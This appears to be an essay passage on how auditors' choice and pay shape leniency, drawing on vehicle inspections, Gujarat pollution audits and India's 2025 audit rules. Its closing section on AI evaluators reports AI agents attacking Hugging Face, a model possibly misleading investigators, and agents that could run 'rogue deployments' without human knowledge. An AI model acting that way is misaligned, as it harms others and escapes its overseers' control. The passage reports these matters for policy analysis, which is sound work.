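The Gujarat experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors, but not how many auditors a plant could choose from. Car inspections offer evidence on whether that number matters. In some American states, thousands of private garages carry out the same test, some across the street from a rival and others miles from one, so researchers can check whether garages with more rivals pass more cars. But hardly anyone has repeated the garages' tests, as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat. That weakens nearly all of this evidence, because researchers mostly have to infer leniency from patterns in the results.

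### What a garage gains by passing a car

An emissions test checks whether a car's pollution controls still work. In the older version, a mechanic runs the car on rollers and measures the gases leaving the tailpipe. California also had mechanics inspect the equipment under the hood. In 2004, New York began testing cars from model year 1996 onwards through the car's computer, which monitors the engine and the pollution controls. A car fails if the computer has detected a fault and turned on the dashboard warning light, or if it hasn't completed enough of its checks. A dishonest mechanic can get a faulty car through either kind of test, though the newer one allows less discretion.

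A garage earns very little from the test itself. New York sets the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee costs more than $2,200 a year, about half of which is typically the garage's gross margin. Keeping that customer is worth roughly $1,100 a year, or 40 to 100 times the price of the test. Garages also benefit from passing old cars because those cars stay on the road and need the most repairs.

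A garage can also make money by failing a car, since the owner then has to get it repaired. But the owner can go elsewhere for the repair and the retest, and an owner who has spent $450 on repairs and still can't get a pass can apply for a one-year exemption. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the repair work from one failure is worth far less than the customer's future business.

With the price fixed, a garage could still compete through shorter waits or a cleaner waiting room, but most drivers care more about whether the car passes. California's regulator of repair shops wrote in 2011 that some stations seemed to pass cars improperly to win customers' loyalty. The main restraint on garages is the risk of losing their licence. New York's Department of Motor Vehicles made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

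### Drivers who go back to the garage that passed them

The first detailed evidence came from California. In *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, Hubbard (1998) used records of individual inspections to study whether private inspectors helped cars pass. He compared their results with those of state officials, who tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside. After allowing for differences between the cars, he estimated that private inspectors' actions cut the share of cars failing from about 40% to about 20%.

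Some of that gap may arise because drivers who know a test is due can have the car serviced first, while drivers stopped at the roadside can't. But dealers failed newer cars about as often as the officials did when the manufacturer's warranty covered the repair, and a pass saves those owners little money. This suggests that favours to owners also mattered, although owners with a warranty also have less reason to prepare the car, which could explain the same result. Chain stores and garages with many inspectors were stricter than small independent garages. Hubbard argues that this is because an inspector in a large shop gains less personally when a satisfied customer returns.

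His follow-up, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001), examined whether drivers reward garages that pass their cars. It covers 29 garages and dealers in a busy commercial district of Fresno, all with a competitor within half a mile. Hubbard looked at 7,519 cars that came in for a test in late 1992 and found a 1990 result for about a third of them. Among drivers who had used one of the 29 businesses in 1990 and came back to the district in 1992, 72% of those whose car had passed returned to the same business, compared with 56% of those whose car had failed.

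After accounting for prices and the type of garage, Hubbard estimated that 70% of drivers would return after a pass and 54% after a failure, which made them about 30% more likely to return after a pass. A failure discouraged them from returning as much as a $22 price increase would have, when these businesses charged $39 on average.

Drivers who switched garages after a failure chose much the same kinds of garage as those who switched after a pass. This makes it more likely that they were reacting to the garage than that the failure had taught them something about their car that made them want a different kind of garage.

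Drivers also tended to avoid garages that failed many other people's cars. Failure rates ranged from 2.8% to 33.3%. Regulators had kept these rates from being published, so drivers probably relied on word of mouth or what they could see. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a garage about $98 a month in test revenue, or $47 in profit. He thought this was within the range of what a garage might earn by repairing one more failed car. The $47 leaves out future repair work, and counting that would make leniency even more attractive. The estimate also depends on a model of how garages set their prices, so it is less certain than the return rates.

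California let garages set their own prices, and those in the sample charged from about $20 to $65. Drivers therefore reward leniency even where garages can compete on price. Fixed prices may increase the pressure on garages to be lenient, but that pressure exists without them.

### Inspectors who change employers

If garages use leniency to keep customers, it should depend partly on the garage and not only on the inspector's character. In *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, Pierce and Snyder (2008) tested this by following inspectors from one employer to another, using data on more than three million tests in a northern US state in 2003 and 2004. Of the 14,766 inspectors, 1,104 had worked at more than one station. They measured each station's leniency from the results of the other inspectors there, adjusting for the age, mileage and model of the cars tested.

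An inspector who moved to a station with a 10% higher pass rate passed about 1.8% more cars than before. The change came almost at once and did not grow with time in the job, which suggests inspectors were responding to the new employer's rules or incentives rather than gradually changing their view of what was acceptable. The shift was more than three times as large at stations that did over 1,000 tests in the two years as at smaller ones.

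Inspectors who changed stations moved less than a fifth of the way towards their new station's pass rate, so they kept most of their old habits. Bennett and colleagues, who include Pierce and Snyder, later cited this result as evidence that leniency is mainly the station's decision, which is a stronger claim than the figures support. The estimate could understate the station's influence if station leniency was measured inaccurately, or overstate it because inspectors chose where to work and may have influenced their new colleagues.

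High pass rates alone don't prove fraud. Pierce and Snyder mention a Massachusetts study that is closer to a backcheck, in which state officials retested cars and measured substantially higher emissions than the original tests had recorded.

*Discretion and manipulation by experts*, a later paper by Pierce and Snyder, reports another sign of leniency. The number of readings dropped abruptly at the legal limit, much as it did for particulate readings from auditors paid by the plants in Gujarat. When the state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, though owners could hardly have repaired so many cars so quickly.

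### Bribes in Mexico City

American undercover operations have rarely caught inspectors taking cash bribes, but bribery seems to have been common in Mexico City. The city requires two tests a year, and in 2003 its central district had 80 licensed centres, nearly all of them private. The environment ministry set the price at 175 pesos, or about $16. Government-approved computers recorded the readings directly, cameras filmed the work and officials made surprise visits. Even so, in 2002 newspaper reporters got a polluting car through six of the seven centres they tried by paying $5 to $40 extra.

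A common fraud was to record a clean car's readings under another car's registration. Two readings from the same car are more alike than readings from two different cars. Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, therefore searched the official 2003 records, which covered 1.6 million vehicles, for readings that were too similar to those of the car tested just before. The pattern appeared at 63 of the 80 centres.

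This method identifies suspicious centres but not the drivers who paid. To estimate how many did, Oliva used the apparently honest centres to calculate how often different kinds of car should pass. She then built a model in which owners can take the test fairly, pay a bribe or put the test off, and fitted it to the pattern of passes and retests. She estimated that at least 9.6% of owners of old cars paid a bribe, averaging about $20. The true share is probably higher, because owners of very dirty cars may have avoided the honest centres, which would make a fair test look easier to pass than it was. The published version, *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva, 2015), kept both estimates.

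A $20 bribe cost much less than the smallest fine for missing the deadline, which was about $79. But reducing corruption in an inspection programme doesn't guarantee that the programme is worth its cost. Oliva roughly estimated that ending the bribery and making retests more expensive would avoid 1,443 tons of pollution and bring $1.5 million in benefits from fewer deaths, but cost car owners $3.7 million.

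Oliva assumed that the centres competed fully over the size of the bribe, and did not compare centres with many rivals to centres with few. Her work shows that drivers will pay for leniency, but it does not show that competition increases leniency. Corruption at the centres also continued after the period her data cover. *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016) reported that Mexico's government announced new measures against it in June 2016, three months after the capital's first air-quality alert in 13 years.

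### Twenty-eight million tests in New York

Bennett and colleagues tested the effect of competition directly, using the results of all 28 million computer-based tests of ordinary petrol vehicles in New York State from 2007 to 2010, at 11,423 stations. For each station, they counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. The average test took place at a station with 1.6 such rivals, but 46% of stations had none.

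They first confirmed that a station loses business when it fails a car. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. The effect in Fresno was about twice as large, but Hubbard counted only drivers who came back to the same district, and two years had passed between tests. Owners in New York were also more likely to go elsewhere if there were more stations nearby. A repair shop manager in Wichita Falls, Texas, said that shops that tested properly lost money when cars that had failed then passed a retest, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Texas Police Target Fraudulent Vehicle Inspection Stations Across State*.

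In the simplest comparison, each extra rival within 0.2 miles went with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate. That sounds negligible, but 93% of cars passed, so only 7% could be affected. Out of 100,000 cars, 7,000 would fail. One more rival reduces that number by 0.07% of 100,000, or 70 cars, and

70 / 7,000 = 1%

So for every hundred cars that would otherwise fail, one passes because of the extra rival. Bennett and colleagues describe this as one in every hundred cars that *should* fail, but the 7,000 are only the cars that stations did fail. If stations were already passing some faulty cars, more than 7,000 should have failed. Studies from California, Mexico and New York suggest that inspectors wrongly pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. In that case, between 8,750 and 14,000 cars should have failed, and 70 is 0.5% to 0.8% of them.

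The estimate rises to 0.089 points after allowing for mileage, car model, age and area. The first rival appears to have about three times the average effect, and pass rates keep rising until about the sixth. The simple model of auditors and their rivals also predicted that each additional rival would matter less.

The effect varies widely by type of station and car. The table shows how much the pass rate changed with each additional rival. Some figures are sums of the researchers' estimates.

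| Tests | Change in pass rate per extra rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All stations | +0.09 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Cars from before the 2001 model year | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | about 0 |
| Ordinary makes | +0.11 |
| Luxury makes | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| Stations testing only their own fleet | −0.82 |

Bennett and colleagues found that luxury car owners were less likely than other owners to switch stations when they had alternatives nearby, so a station has less to gain by pleasing them. Competition made no clear difference to luxury cars' inspection results, as would be expected if stations are lenient in order to keep customers.

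### New stations

Bennett and colleagues expected new stations, which struggled to survive, to be especially lenient. Of the stations that opened during the study, 40% stopped testing within a year and another 34% in the second year. New stations responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did, and the researchers concluded that newcomers lead the race to the bottom.

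Their figures support this only where stations have many rivals nearby. Among stations with no nearby rivals, new ones had a pass rate 0.96 percentage points lower than established ones. Each rival narrowed that gap by 0.22 points, so new stations became more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals (0.96 / 0.22 is about 4.4). Only 684 of the 11,423 stations, or 6%, had that many. In most places, new stations were apparently a little stricter than established ones, perhaps because their staff were still learning or because they wanted the repair work.

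Competition also seems to have reduced the number of strict stations more than it created very lenient ones. Of the stations with no rival nearby, 10.9% were in the strictest tenth of all stations, compared with 9.1% of those with at least one rival. The difference in the shares that were in the most lenient tenth was smaller and could be due to chance.

### How much leniency nearby rivals explain

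Bennett and colleagues estimated that nearby rivals led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years, equal to about 2% of the roughly two million failures in that time. This is far less than the 20% to 50% of faulty cars that inspectors are thought to pass wrongly. Either most leniency has other causes, or counting stations within two blocks captures only a small part of competition. Both are plausible, because a garage with no rival nearby still wants the driver's repair business, and in most places the driver can reach another garage within a few minutes.

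The researchers argue that even 39,000 cars matter, because the dirtiest 1% of cars produce about 20% of all car emissions. If the wrongly passed cars were all that dirty, they would each pollute about 20 times as much as the average car. But the computer-based test can detect a fault before emissions become severe, so many of them were probably much cleaner.

### Other explanations for the New York result

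Bennett and colleagues concede that they can't prove that competition caused the higher pass rates, because stations choose where to open and areas with many stations might have better cars. When they compared cars of the same make, model, age and mileage in the same broad area, the effect was slightly larger. But they had no information about the owners, so they couldn't rule out that owners near clusters of stations look after their cars better.

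The 442 stations that serve only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by city governments, universities and utilities, help with this problem because they can't lose customers to nearby garages. Their pass rates fell as the number of nearby stations increased. If density raised pass rates for some reason unrelated to competition, it should have raised them at these stations too.

The fall was large, at 0.82 percentage points for each nearby station, and the argument about competition doesn't explain it. Fleet vehicles in dense areas probably get heavier wear than those elsewhere, in ways the data don't record. If ordinary cars in dense areas do too, the estimate for garages open to the public is too low. But fleet stations are an imperfect comparison, because they did fewer than 1% of the tests and fleet vehicles such as police vans are quite different from family cars.

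Where there were no other stations nearby, fleet stations, which test their own organisation's vehicles, had a pass rate about 4.3 percentage points lower than that of garages open to the public. This complicates the usual ranking of audits by independence, in which first-party audits like these are the least trustworthy. Harder use of fleet vehicles may again explain the difference. A city mechanic who gains nothing from a pass may also be stricter than a garage owner who wants the driver's business.

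Mechanics who work near each other might share techniques for getting cars to pass. Fleet mechanics could learn these techniques from their neighbours too but might have no reason to use them, so the fleet comparison doesn't rule out this explanation. The luxury cars are better evidence against it, because mechanics could use the same techniques on them, yet competition did not raise their pass rate. Bennett and colleagues add that the techniques are easy and that mechanics often change jobs, so even mechanics at an isolated garage could probably learn them. They think shared know-how may explain part of the difference between new and established stations.

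A third possibility is that competition raises pass rates by making testing more honest. A garage with no competitors might wrongly fail sound cars to sell repairs, and competition from a rival would make it stop. Pierce and Snyder accept that some stations that get customers from passing traffic may wrongly fail cars, but say that faking a failed emissions test is much harder than faking a pass. Drivers can also get a second opinion and complain to the regulator.

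The results for older and newer cars also count against this explanation. New York's rules let cars from before the 2001 model year pass with more of the car computer's self-checks incomplete, which made it easier to pass them wrongly. The entire effect of competition was among these older cars. If rivals were mainly stopping garages from failing sound cars, the effect should have appeared among newer cars too, since the stricter rule made those easier to fail. However, older cars also fail more often, which leaves more room for leniency of any kind. Comparing cars from just before and just after the 2001 cut-off would have been more convincing.

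Hubbard's roadside comparison supports the same conclusion, since private garages in California failed about half as many cars as state officials did. Competition is therefore more likely to have made New York's garages lenient than honest, though independently retesting a sample of cars would give much better evidence.

### Sweden, where inspectors can't sell repairs

Until July 2010, a state-controlled company carried out every car inspection in Sweden. The country then opened the market to private firms. Unlike in New York, inspection firms in Sweden may not do repairs or any other business, and they set their own prices. According to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021), parliament expected the change to bring lower prices and more choice while keeping safety and environmental checks at a high standard.

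The number of stations rose from 190 to 422 by August 2015, and the median station went from having one competitor within 28 kilometres to having four. Economists analysed all 22.5 million inspections of light vehicles in those five years. An increase from three competitors to four was associated with a rise of about 0.8% in a station's pass rate. Because they followed the same stations over time, lasting differences between stations' customers cannot explain this rise.

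New stations might also have opened where cars were in bad condition and failed often, which would hide part of the effect. The economists therefore used changes in local population to predict where stations would open, and the estimate rose to 1.9%. That figure is less reliable because it depends on population growth not affecting pass rates in any other way. For example, growing towns may attract people with better-kept cars, although the economists controlled for average car age and local incomes.

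The ban on repairs removed the stations' most valuable reward for leniency, but they still needed drivers to choose them. *Deregulation, choice and competition in the motor vehicle inspection market* (Habte, 2018) found that Swedish car owners would pay 41 kronor, or 9% of the average price, to avoid driving one extra kilometre. They also considered price, opening hours and station size and, other things being equal, preferred stations with higher pass rates.

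The results could also mean that stations without competitors fail too many cars, since Swedish stations charge for reinspections and could profit from the extra failures. But when the economists treated local monopolies separately, the effect of competition became larger, so monopolies alone are unlikely to have produced the result. Still, nobody retested the cars, so it isn't certain how many of the extra passes were wrong.

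New stations in Sweden were not more lenient either. Stations that existed before the reform had pass rates 0.84 percentage points higher than those that opened later. This raw comparison doesn't adjust for differences between their customers, but it is another reason to doubt that new firms are usually the first to lower standards.

The economists recommended that regulators concentrate their supervision where stations have the most competitors. Bennett and colleagues made a similar suggestion for American garages. Sweden, however, has few officials supervising stations. In *Market supervision of the vehicle inspection market*, the Swedish Transport Agency describes a team of six, of whom four mainly visit stations and two mainly analyse data. If those four covered the 422 stations open in 2015, each would be responsible for about 105.

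## Which part of the Gujarat reform matters, and what governments adopted

A government can make auditors stricter by supervising them more closely, as economists recommended for garages in New York and Sweden. It can also stop auditees from choosing their auditors, change who pays, or raise the fee. The Gujarat experiment made all these changes at once. That was a good way to find out whether reform could work, but it gives little guidance to a government that wants to adopt only some of the changes, as Gujarat itself has since done.

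### Four changes in one package

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately. Suppose they had tried to, with one group of plants for every combination of three changes: random assignment, an adequate fixed fee and backchecks. That makes eight groups of about 59 plants. Comparing any two groups would have used a quarter of the sample, which doubles the standard error. In the actual experiment, the standard error for the fall in false passes was 3.9 percentage points, so it would have risen to about 7.8. An experiment has a good chance (80%) of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 2.8 times the standard error, and

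2.8 × 7.8 = 22 points

The whole package reduced false passes by 23 percentage points. A trial of the same size split into eight groups could therefore have missed the effect of any single part unless that part produced nearly all of the reduction.

The researchers also expected some of the parts to achieve little alone. For example, if a government pays auditors from a central pool but still lets plants choose them, auditors have the same reason as before to be known as lenient. The pool could even make matters worse, because a plant that pays nothing has no reason to look for a cheap auditor and can choose on leniency alone, as New York drivers can when every garage charges the same price.

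Random assignment needs a fee that covers the cost of sampling, and without backchecks neither the assignment nor the fee does much to prevent bribes. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. In Gujarat, the higher fee probably gave auditors little more to lose, because the trial lasted only two years and taking all the samples used up the extra pay.

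Duflo and colleagues argue persuasively that backchecks are a weak remedy while plants choose their auditors, but the argument is mostly theoretical, and one result from the experiment fits it poorly. In the last audit season, after a backcheck at one of their clients, audit firms seemed to report more accurately, even on plants that had chosen and paid them. This tentative evidence suggests that checking may do some good without the other changes.

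Who funds the audit may matter least, as long as the plant can't choose the auditor, dismiss it or bargain over the fee. In the study of factory audits for foreign buyers, the buyer usually chose the auditor, and auditors reported only slightly fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid. No study has isolated the effect of random assignment. The evidence for accuracy bonuses is slightly better, because reported pollution in Gujarat jumped when they began, although other things changed at the same time.

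### What Gujarat adopted

The pollution board's leadership approved a new audit scheme in 2012. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a report by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the experiment, describes the scheme's three elements: random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee, and rechecks by academic auditors. The High Court had created the audits, so it had to approve any change to them, and it did not approve this one until 2015. The board introduced the new scheme that January. In March it began using software that assigns auditors at random, so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the match, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

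| | Before the reform | Experiment in 2010 | Statewide scheme from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, by lot | Software, by lot |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The plant |
| Fee | Negotiated | Set in advance | Set in advance |
| Independent rechecks on site | None | 20% of readings | Approved, but not in use by 2019 |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | Yes | Not among the approved changes |

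Accounts of the rechecks differ. When the reform began, J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the board's new guidelines required someone to double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie found that in 2019 the board's officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and had not hired academics to repeat readings at the plants. Both accounts can be true if the requirement was written into the guidelines but not carried out. 3ie funded the research and had good reason to show that it had been influential, so its admission that a main element was missing is believable.

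A former board official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. No official explained why the board had postponed rechecks. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have resisted.

The board also left out the central pool. According to J-PAL, plants pay a fixed fee for the audit, but J-PAL doesn't specify whether they pay the auditor directly. If they do, a plant could still pressure a strict auditor by paying late. The size of the fee matters more, because if it didn't keep up with laboratory charges, audits would eventually cost more than they earn again.

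The reform therefore removed the auditor's main reason to please the plant but did much less to stop bribes and invented readings. An official who reads the reports might notice that too many figures fall just under the limit, but cannot tell from the reports alone whether a believable figure came from a real sample.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how accurate the audits have been since 2015. J-PAL updated its account in September 2022 to add newer research, including a trial of emissions trading in Surat, but reported no evaluation of the statewide audits. The evidence that Gujarat's reform works still comes from the experiment, which had rechecks and bonuses that the statewide scheme lacked.

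### How to separate the parts

Gujarat's partial reform would make it easier to find out what rechecks add. The board could pick half of its audit firms at random and tell them that engineering colleges will repeat some of their readings. The colleges would also repeat some of the other firms' readings without warning them, because checking a report's accuracy requires a second measurement. If the warned firms reported more accurately, the difference would be the effect of expecting a recheck. If word spread to the other firms, as it may have in 2010, the test would understate that effect.

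A similar trial could test whether it matters who pays the auditor. Every plant would have a randomly assigned auditor and the same fixed fee, but half of the plants would pay the auditor directly and half would pay into a fund that pays the auditors. The board could also vary the fee at random to test whether its size matters. This could include fees too low to cover the cost of sampling, though the board might hesitate to pay for audits it expects to be bad.

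The board could also check the accuracy of audits at little cost, using equipment already in place. J-PAL reports that 344 factories in Surat that burn solid fuel had monitors sending live readings of their particulate emissions. Where these factories also file audits, researchers could compare the auditor's figure with the monitor's reading for the same hour. If the monitors work properly and the factories have not interfered with them, this would show how accurate the audits are now, but not which part of the reform was responsible.

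### Other states, and the national rules of 2025

Other Indian governments admired Gujarat's scheme for years but did not copy it. The national planning body and the commerce ministry both cited it as a model. The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted widely on versions of it, but 3ie found that neither had changed its system. Neither state had third-party auditors to reform, and as of 2019 plants there only had to certify their own compliance once a year.

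In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules. They create a profession of registered auditors who can take samples, report violations and, if an authority asks, calculate how much compensation a polluter should pay. The ministry presented the audits as a supplement to official inspections, which were badly understaffed. Mongabay India, an environmental news site, reported that 5,671 of the 11,562 approved posts at the state pollution boards were vacant.

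Rule 13 adopts the main lesson from Gujarat by requiring "a random assignment method" for matching auditors to projects, subject to the rules on conflicts of interest. But rule 3 allows an auditor to carry out an audit "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company behind the project. The rules don't specify how these two provisions fit together. Perhaps a company can only request an audit, and someone else must then choose the auditor at random. Or perhaps random assignment applies only when a public body orders the audit, and companies may otherwise hire whom they like.

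Rule 13 favours the stricter interpretation because it makes no exception for audits that companies commission, but other parts of the rules support the looser one. Rule 4 lets auditors enter a site, take samples and demand documents only when a government body has assigned the audit. An auditor working for the company would need its permission to do these things, which makes sense if the company is an ordinary client. Mongabay India also describes the rules as letting industries hire auditors to check their own compliance.

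Letting a company hire an auditor for its own purposes does no harm if regulators treat the report as a self-assessment. The danger is that the report will count as an official audit, since both kinds would come from people with the same registration and the rules don't require different labels.

Rule 12, on conflicts of interest, is detailed but doesn't specifically address the audit fee. An auditor may not be the relative, employee or business partner of a project's owner, accept gifts from the company, or audit an environmental plan that the auditor wrote. The rule also prohibits contractual ties "outside the audit", so the audit contract is evidently acceptable. Another clause prohibits any financial interest in the project, including a reasonable expectation of financial gain. Read literally, that clause could cover an auditor who hopes the company will hire him again next year. It could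 equally cover the fee for the current audit, so the ministry probably didn't intend such a broad reading.

Rule 14 leaves the amount of the fee, and how it reaches the auditor, to "any guidelines" the government may issue. The guidelines could create a central pool, fix a fee that the company pays, or leave the price to bargaining. Under bargaining, an auditor chosen at random could demand a high price for a favorable report.

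The rules set no rate of rechecks. A supervising agency must monitor auditors, and the government can ban anyone who falsifies or conceals data, temporarily or for life. These penalties are serious, but they depend on someone discovering the false report. Under Rule 16, an official's report normally prevails over an auditor's if the two conflict, with written reasons and a senior officer's approval. The rule doesn't require officials to recheck auditors' work.

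### Guidelines that had yet to arrive

Much of the national scheme was still not in place in mid-2026. On 18 March, the ministry appointed the National Productivity Council, a body under the commerce ministry, as supervising agency for five years. On 26 May, the council told would-be auditors in a notice that application forms "will be available soon". In its *Corrigendum*, the council asked everyone to disregard draft guidelines that had appeared on its website by mistake and wait for final versions approved by the ministry.

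Ten days after the notice about forms, the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, told the news agency ANI that the government had made environmental audits mandatory for companies with environmental permits, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). But the 2025 rules don't themselves make audits mandatory. They don't list which companies need an audit or set a schedule, and Mondaq's legal commentary, *India's New Environment Audit Rules*, notes that they place no direct compliance duties on the companies under audit. Another law or order would have to require the audits. Without one, the worst polluters could avoid an audit, as some plants in Gujarat did even where audits were compulsory.

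Critics of the rules disagree about what most needs fixing. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* recommends changes similar to the Gujarat package: pooled fees, random assignment with rotation, and repeat audits focused on the riskiest sites. Debadityo Sinha of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank, told Mongabay India that the scheme depends on the supervising agency, which could become "pliant" to industry or government. He said this before the ministry chose the National Productivity Council as that agency. The council's director-general has since cited its long experience advising on sustainability as a qualification. That experience may be useful, but the council would have a conflict of interest if it sold advice to companies whose auditors it supervised.

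Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former head of Bihar's pollution board, was more concerned about what happens after an audit. He told Mongabay India that auditors can report violations, but the authorities still have to act on them. The boards often rely on other bodies to close plants or collect compensation, which causes delays. The Gujarat experiment supports his concern, since the plants that cleaned up were mostly those at risk of the board's harshest penalties.

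In *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, law students Nida Adeel and Viraj Thakur argue that letting officials overrule auditors makes audits merely advisory and adds a second layer of cost. They would treat an audit as valid unless there is evidence of a serious error or a conflict of interest, and have regulators review a random sample. Random review is a good idea for the same reasons that backchecks were useful in Gujarat. But presuming that these auditors are right seems premature until somebody has measured their accuracy. The power to overrule them also carries a risk, because a company with a bad audit could press a friendly official to overrule it.

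Adeel and Thakur also point out that the rules require a public list of auditors but don't require their reports to be published. Auditors must keep project information confidential, and unauthorised disclosure counts as misconduct. People who live near a plant may therefore know who audited it without learning what the auditor found.

### California sends some drivers to stricter garages

California has tried to make vehicle inspectors stricter without assigning them or paying them from a pool. Its smog-check programme tests most older cars every two years at private stations. Since 2013 the state has told the owners of some cars, mainly those it expects to fail, to use a station with "STAR" certification, which a station gets and keeps by meeting performance standards. The owner still chooses which STAR station to use and pays it.

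One standard compares how often a station fails cars with how often similar cars fail elsewhere. Under another, a station's score falls if the cars it passed do unusually badly at their next inspection, and it may lose its certification and the business that comes with it. The next inspection works like a delayed version of the engineering college's backcheck.

Judging a station by how the cars it passed do at their next test costs the state little, because drivers have to take that test anyway, but it is less reliable than a proper backcheck. A car can develop a fault in the two years between tests, so the state has to judge a station on many cars rather than one. If the next station is lenient too, a faulty car will pass again and the first station will look honest. A new station also has no record to judge, and in New York new stations responded most to competition.

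In the simple model of leniency, California's scheme increases what a lenient station can lose but leaves the reward for pleasing a driver in place. Drivers can still look for the easiest station on the list, though they have fewer to choose from. No experiment has compared the scheme with random assignment, so it is uncertain whether this is enough.

The same approach could help a pollution board that can't afford to recheck many plants. The board could recheck a small sample of each audit firm's readings and allow only the more accurate firms to audit the plants most likely to exceed the limits. Accurate firms would then gain business from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to avoid them in Gujarat's old market.

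## How evaluators of AI companies are chosen and paid

California decides which garages may test cars, though drivers choose among them. No American or British authority yet decides who may test the models of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developers decide who gets access and on what terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote in a technical report that outside assessors can help confirm a company's safety claims and supplement its expertise, and that its member firms use them "where appropriate".

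*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people do this work full-time, most of them at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. It also found that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate their contracts in private. Outsiders rarely learn what access an evaluator had or what it was free to publish, and sometimes don't learn its name, so much of what is known about these arrangements comes from the evaluators themselves.

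### METR: no fees, but free access

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It says on its website that it relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include several large foundations and the British government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, which is stricter than its earlier policy. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they came from people below the senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

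METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which Barnes listed among its conflicting incentives. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, METR investigated. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the investigation used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. METR used the credits to have an OpenAI model read the records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

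METR could spend the credits only on OpenAI's models, so they were not income, and they probably cost OpenAI less than the list price. But without them, METR would have had to raise the money or read far fewer messages. Using an OpenAI model to read the messages is at least as worrying as accepting the credits. As a check, METR could have had another company's model reread a sample.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about working with developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the unedited reasoning the models write as they work. The companies also gave METR confidential information about how they use and monitor AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or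 permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

The companies could not veto the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. However, until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without the public knowing. Companies could also redact or anonymise confidential details, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions.

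METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these terms and some later decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and a cautious evaluator might drop such claims anyway. But it's hard to believe METR would have been equally reluctant to include weak claims that flattered the companies.

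So refusing fees doesn't remove the conflict of interest. In the simple model of leniency, V was the long-run value of a client to its auditor. For METR, V is the value of access to the developer's next AI model, which only the developer can grant. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant as a client could look for another, but METR has only a few frontier developers to work with.

METR has not always presented itself as an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements with guaranteed access. The 2026 exercise went further, but METR warned that the exercise was not designed to provide "robust accountability".

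### Apollo Research: fees at market rates

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price. It refuses work if the fee depends on the outcome, and it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not work on that company's evaluation.

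These rules cover shareholdings and side payments but not an evaluator's hope of winning another contract. Apollo's published norms don't limit how much of its income may come from one developer.

Donors have also supported Apollo. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records one grant of $2,178,700. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, because it doubted that a non-profit could meet the demand for its work. It raised money from investors to build software that monitors AI coding agents and planned to offer it first to companies at the forefront of developing or using such agents.

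A developer could therefore buy both evaluations and software from Apollo. After Enron, the US Congress restricted this kind of combination for company auditors. Apollo has a separate product team and has reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put its mission first. The seat partly protects Apollo from investor pressure, but a developer could still respond to a critical evaluation by cancelling both contracts.

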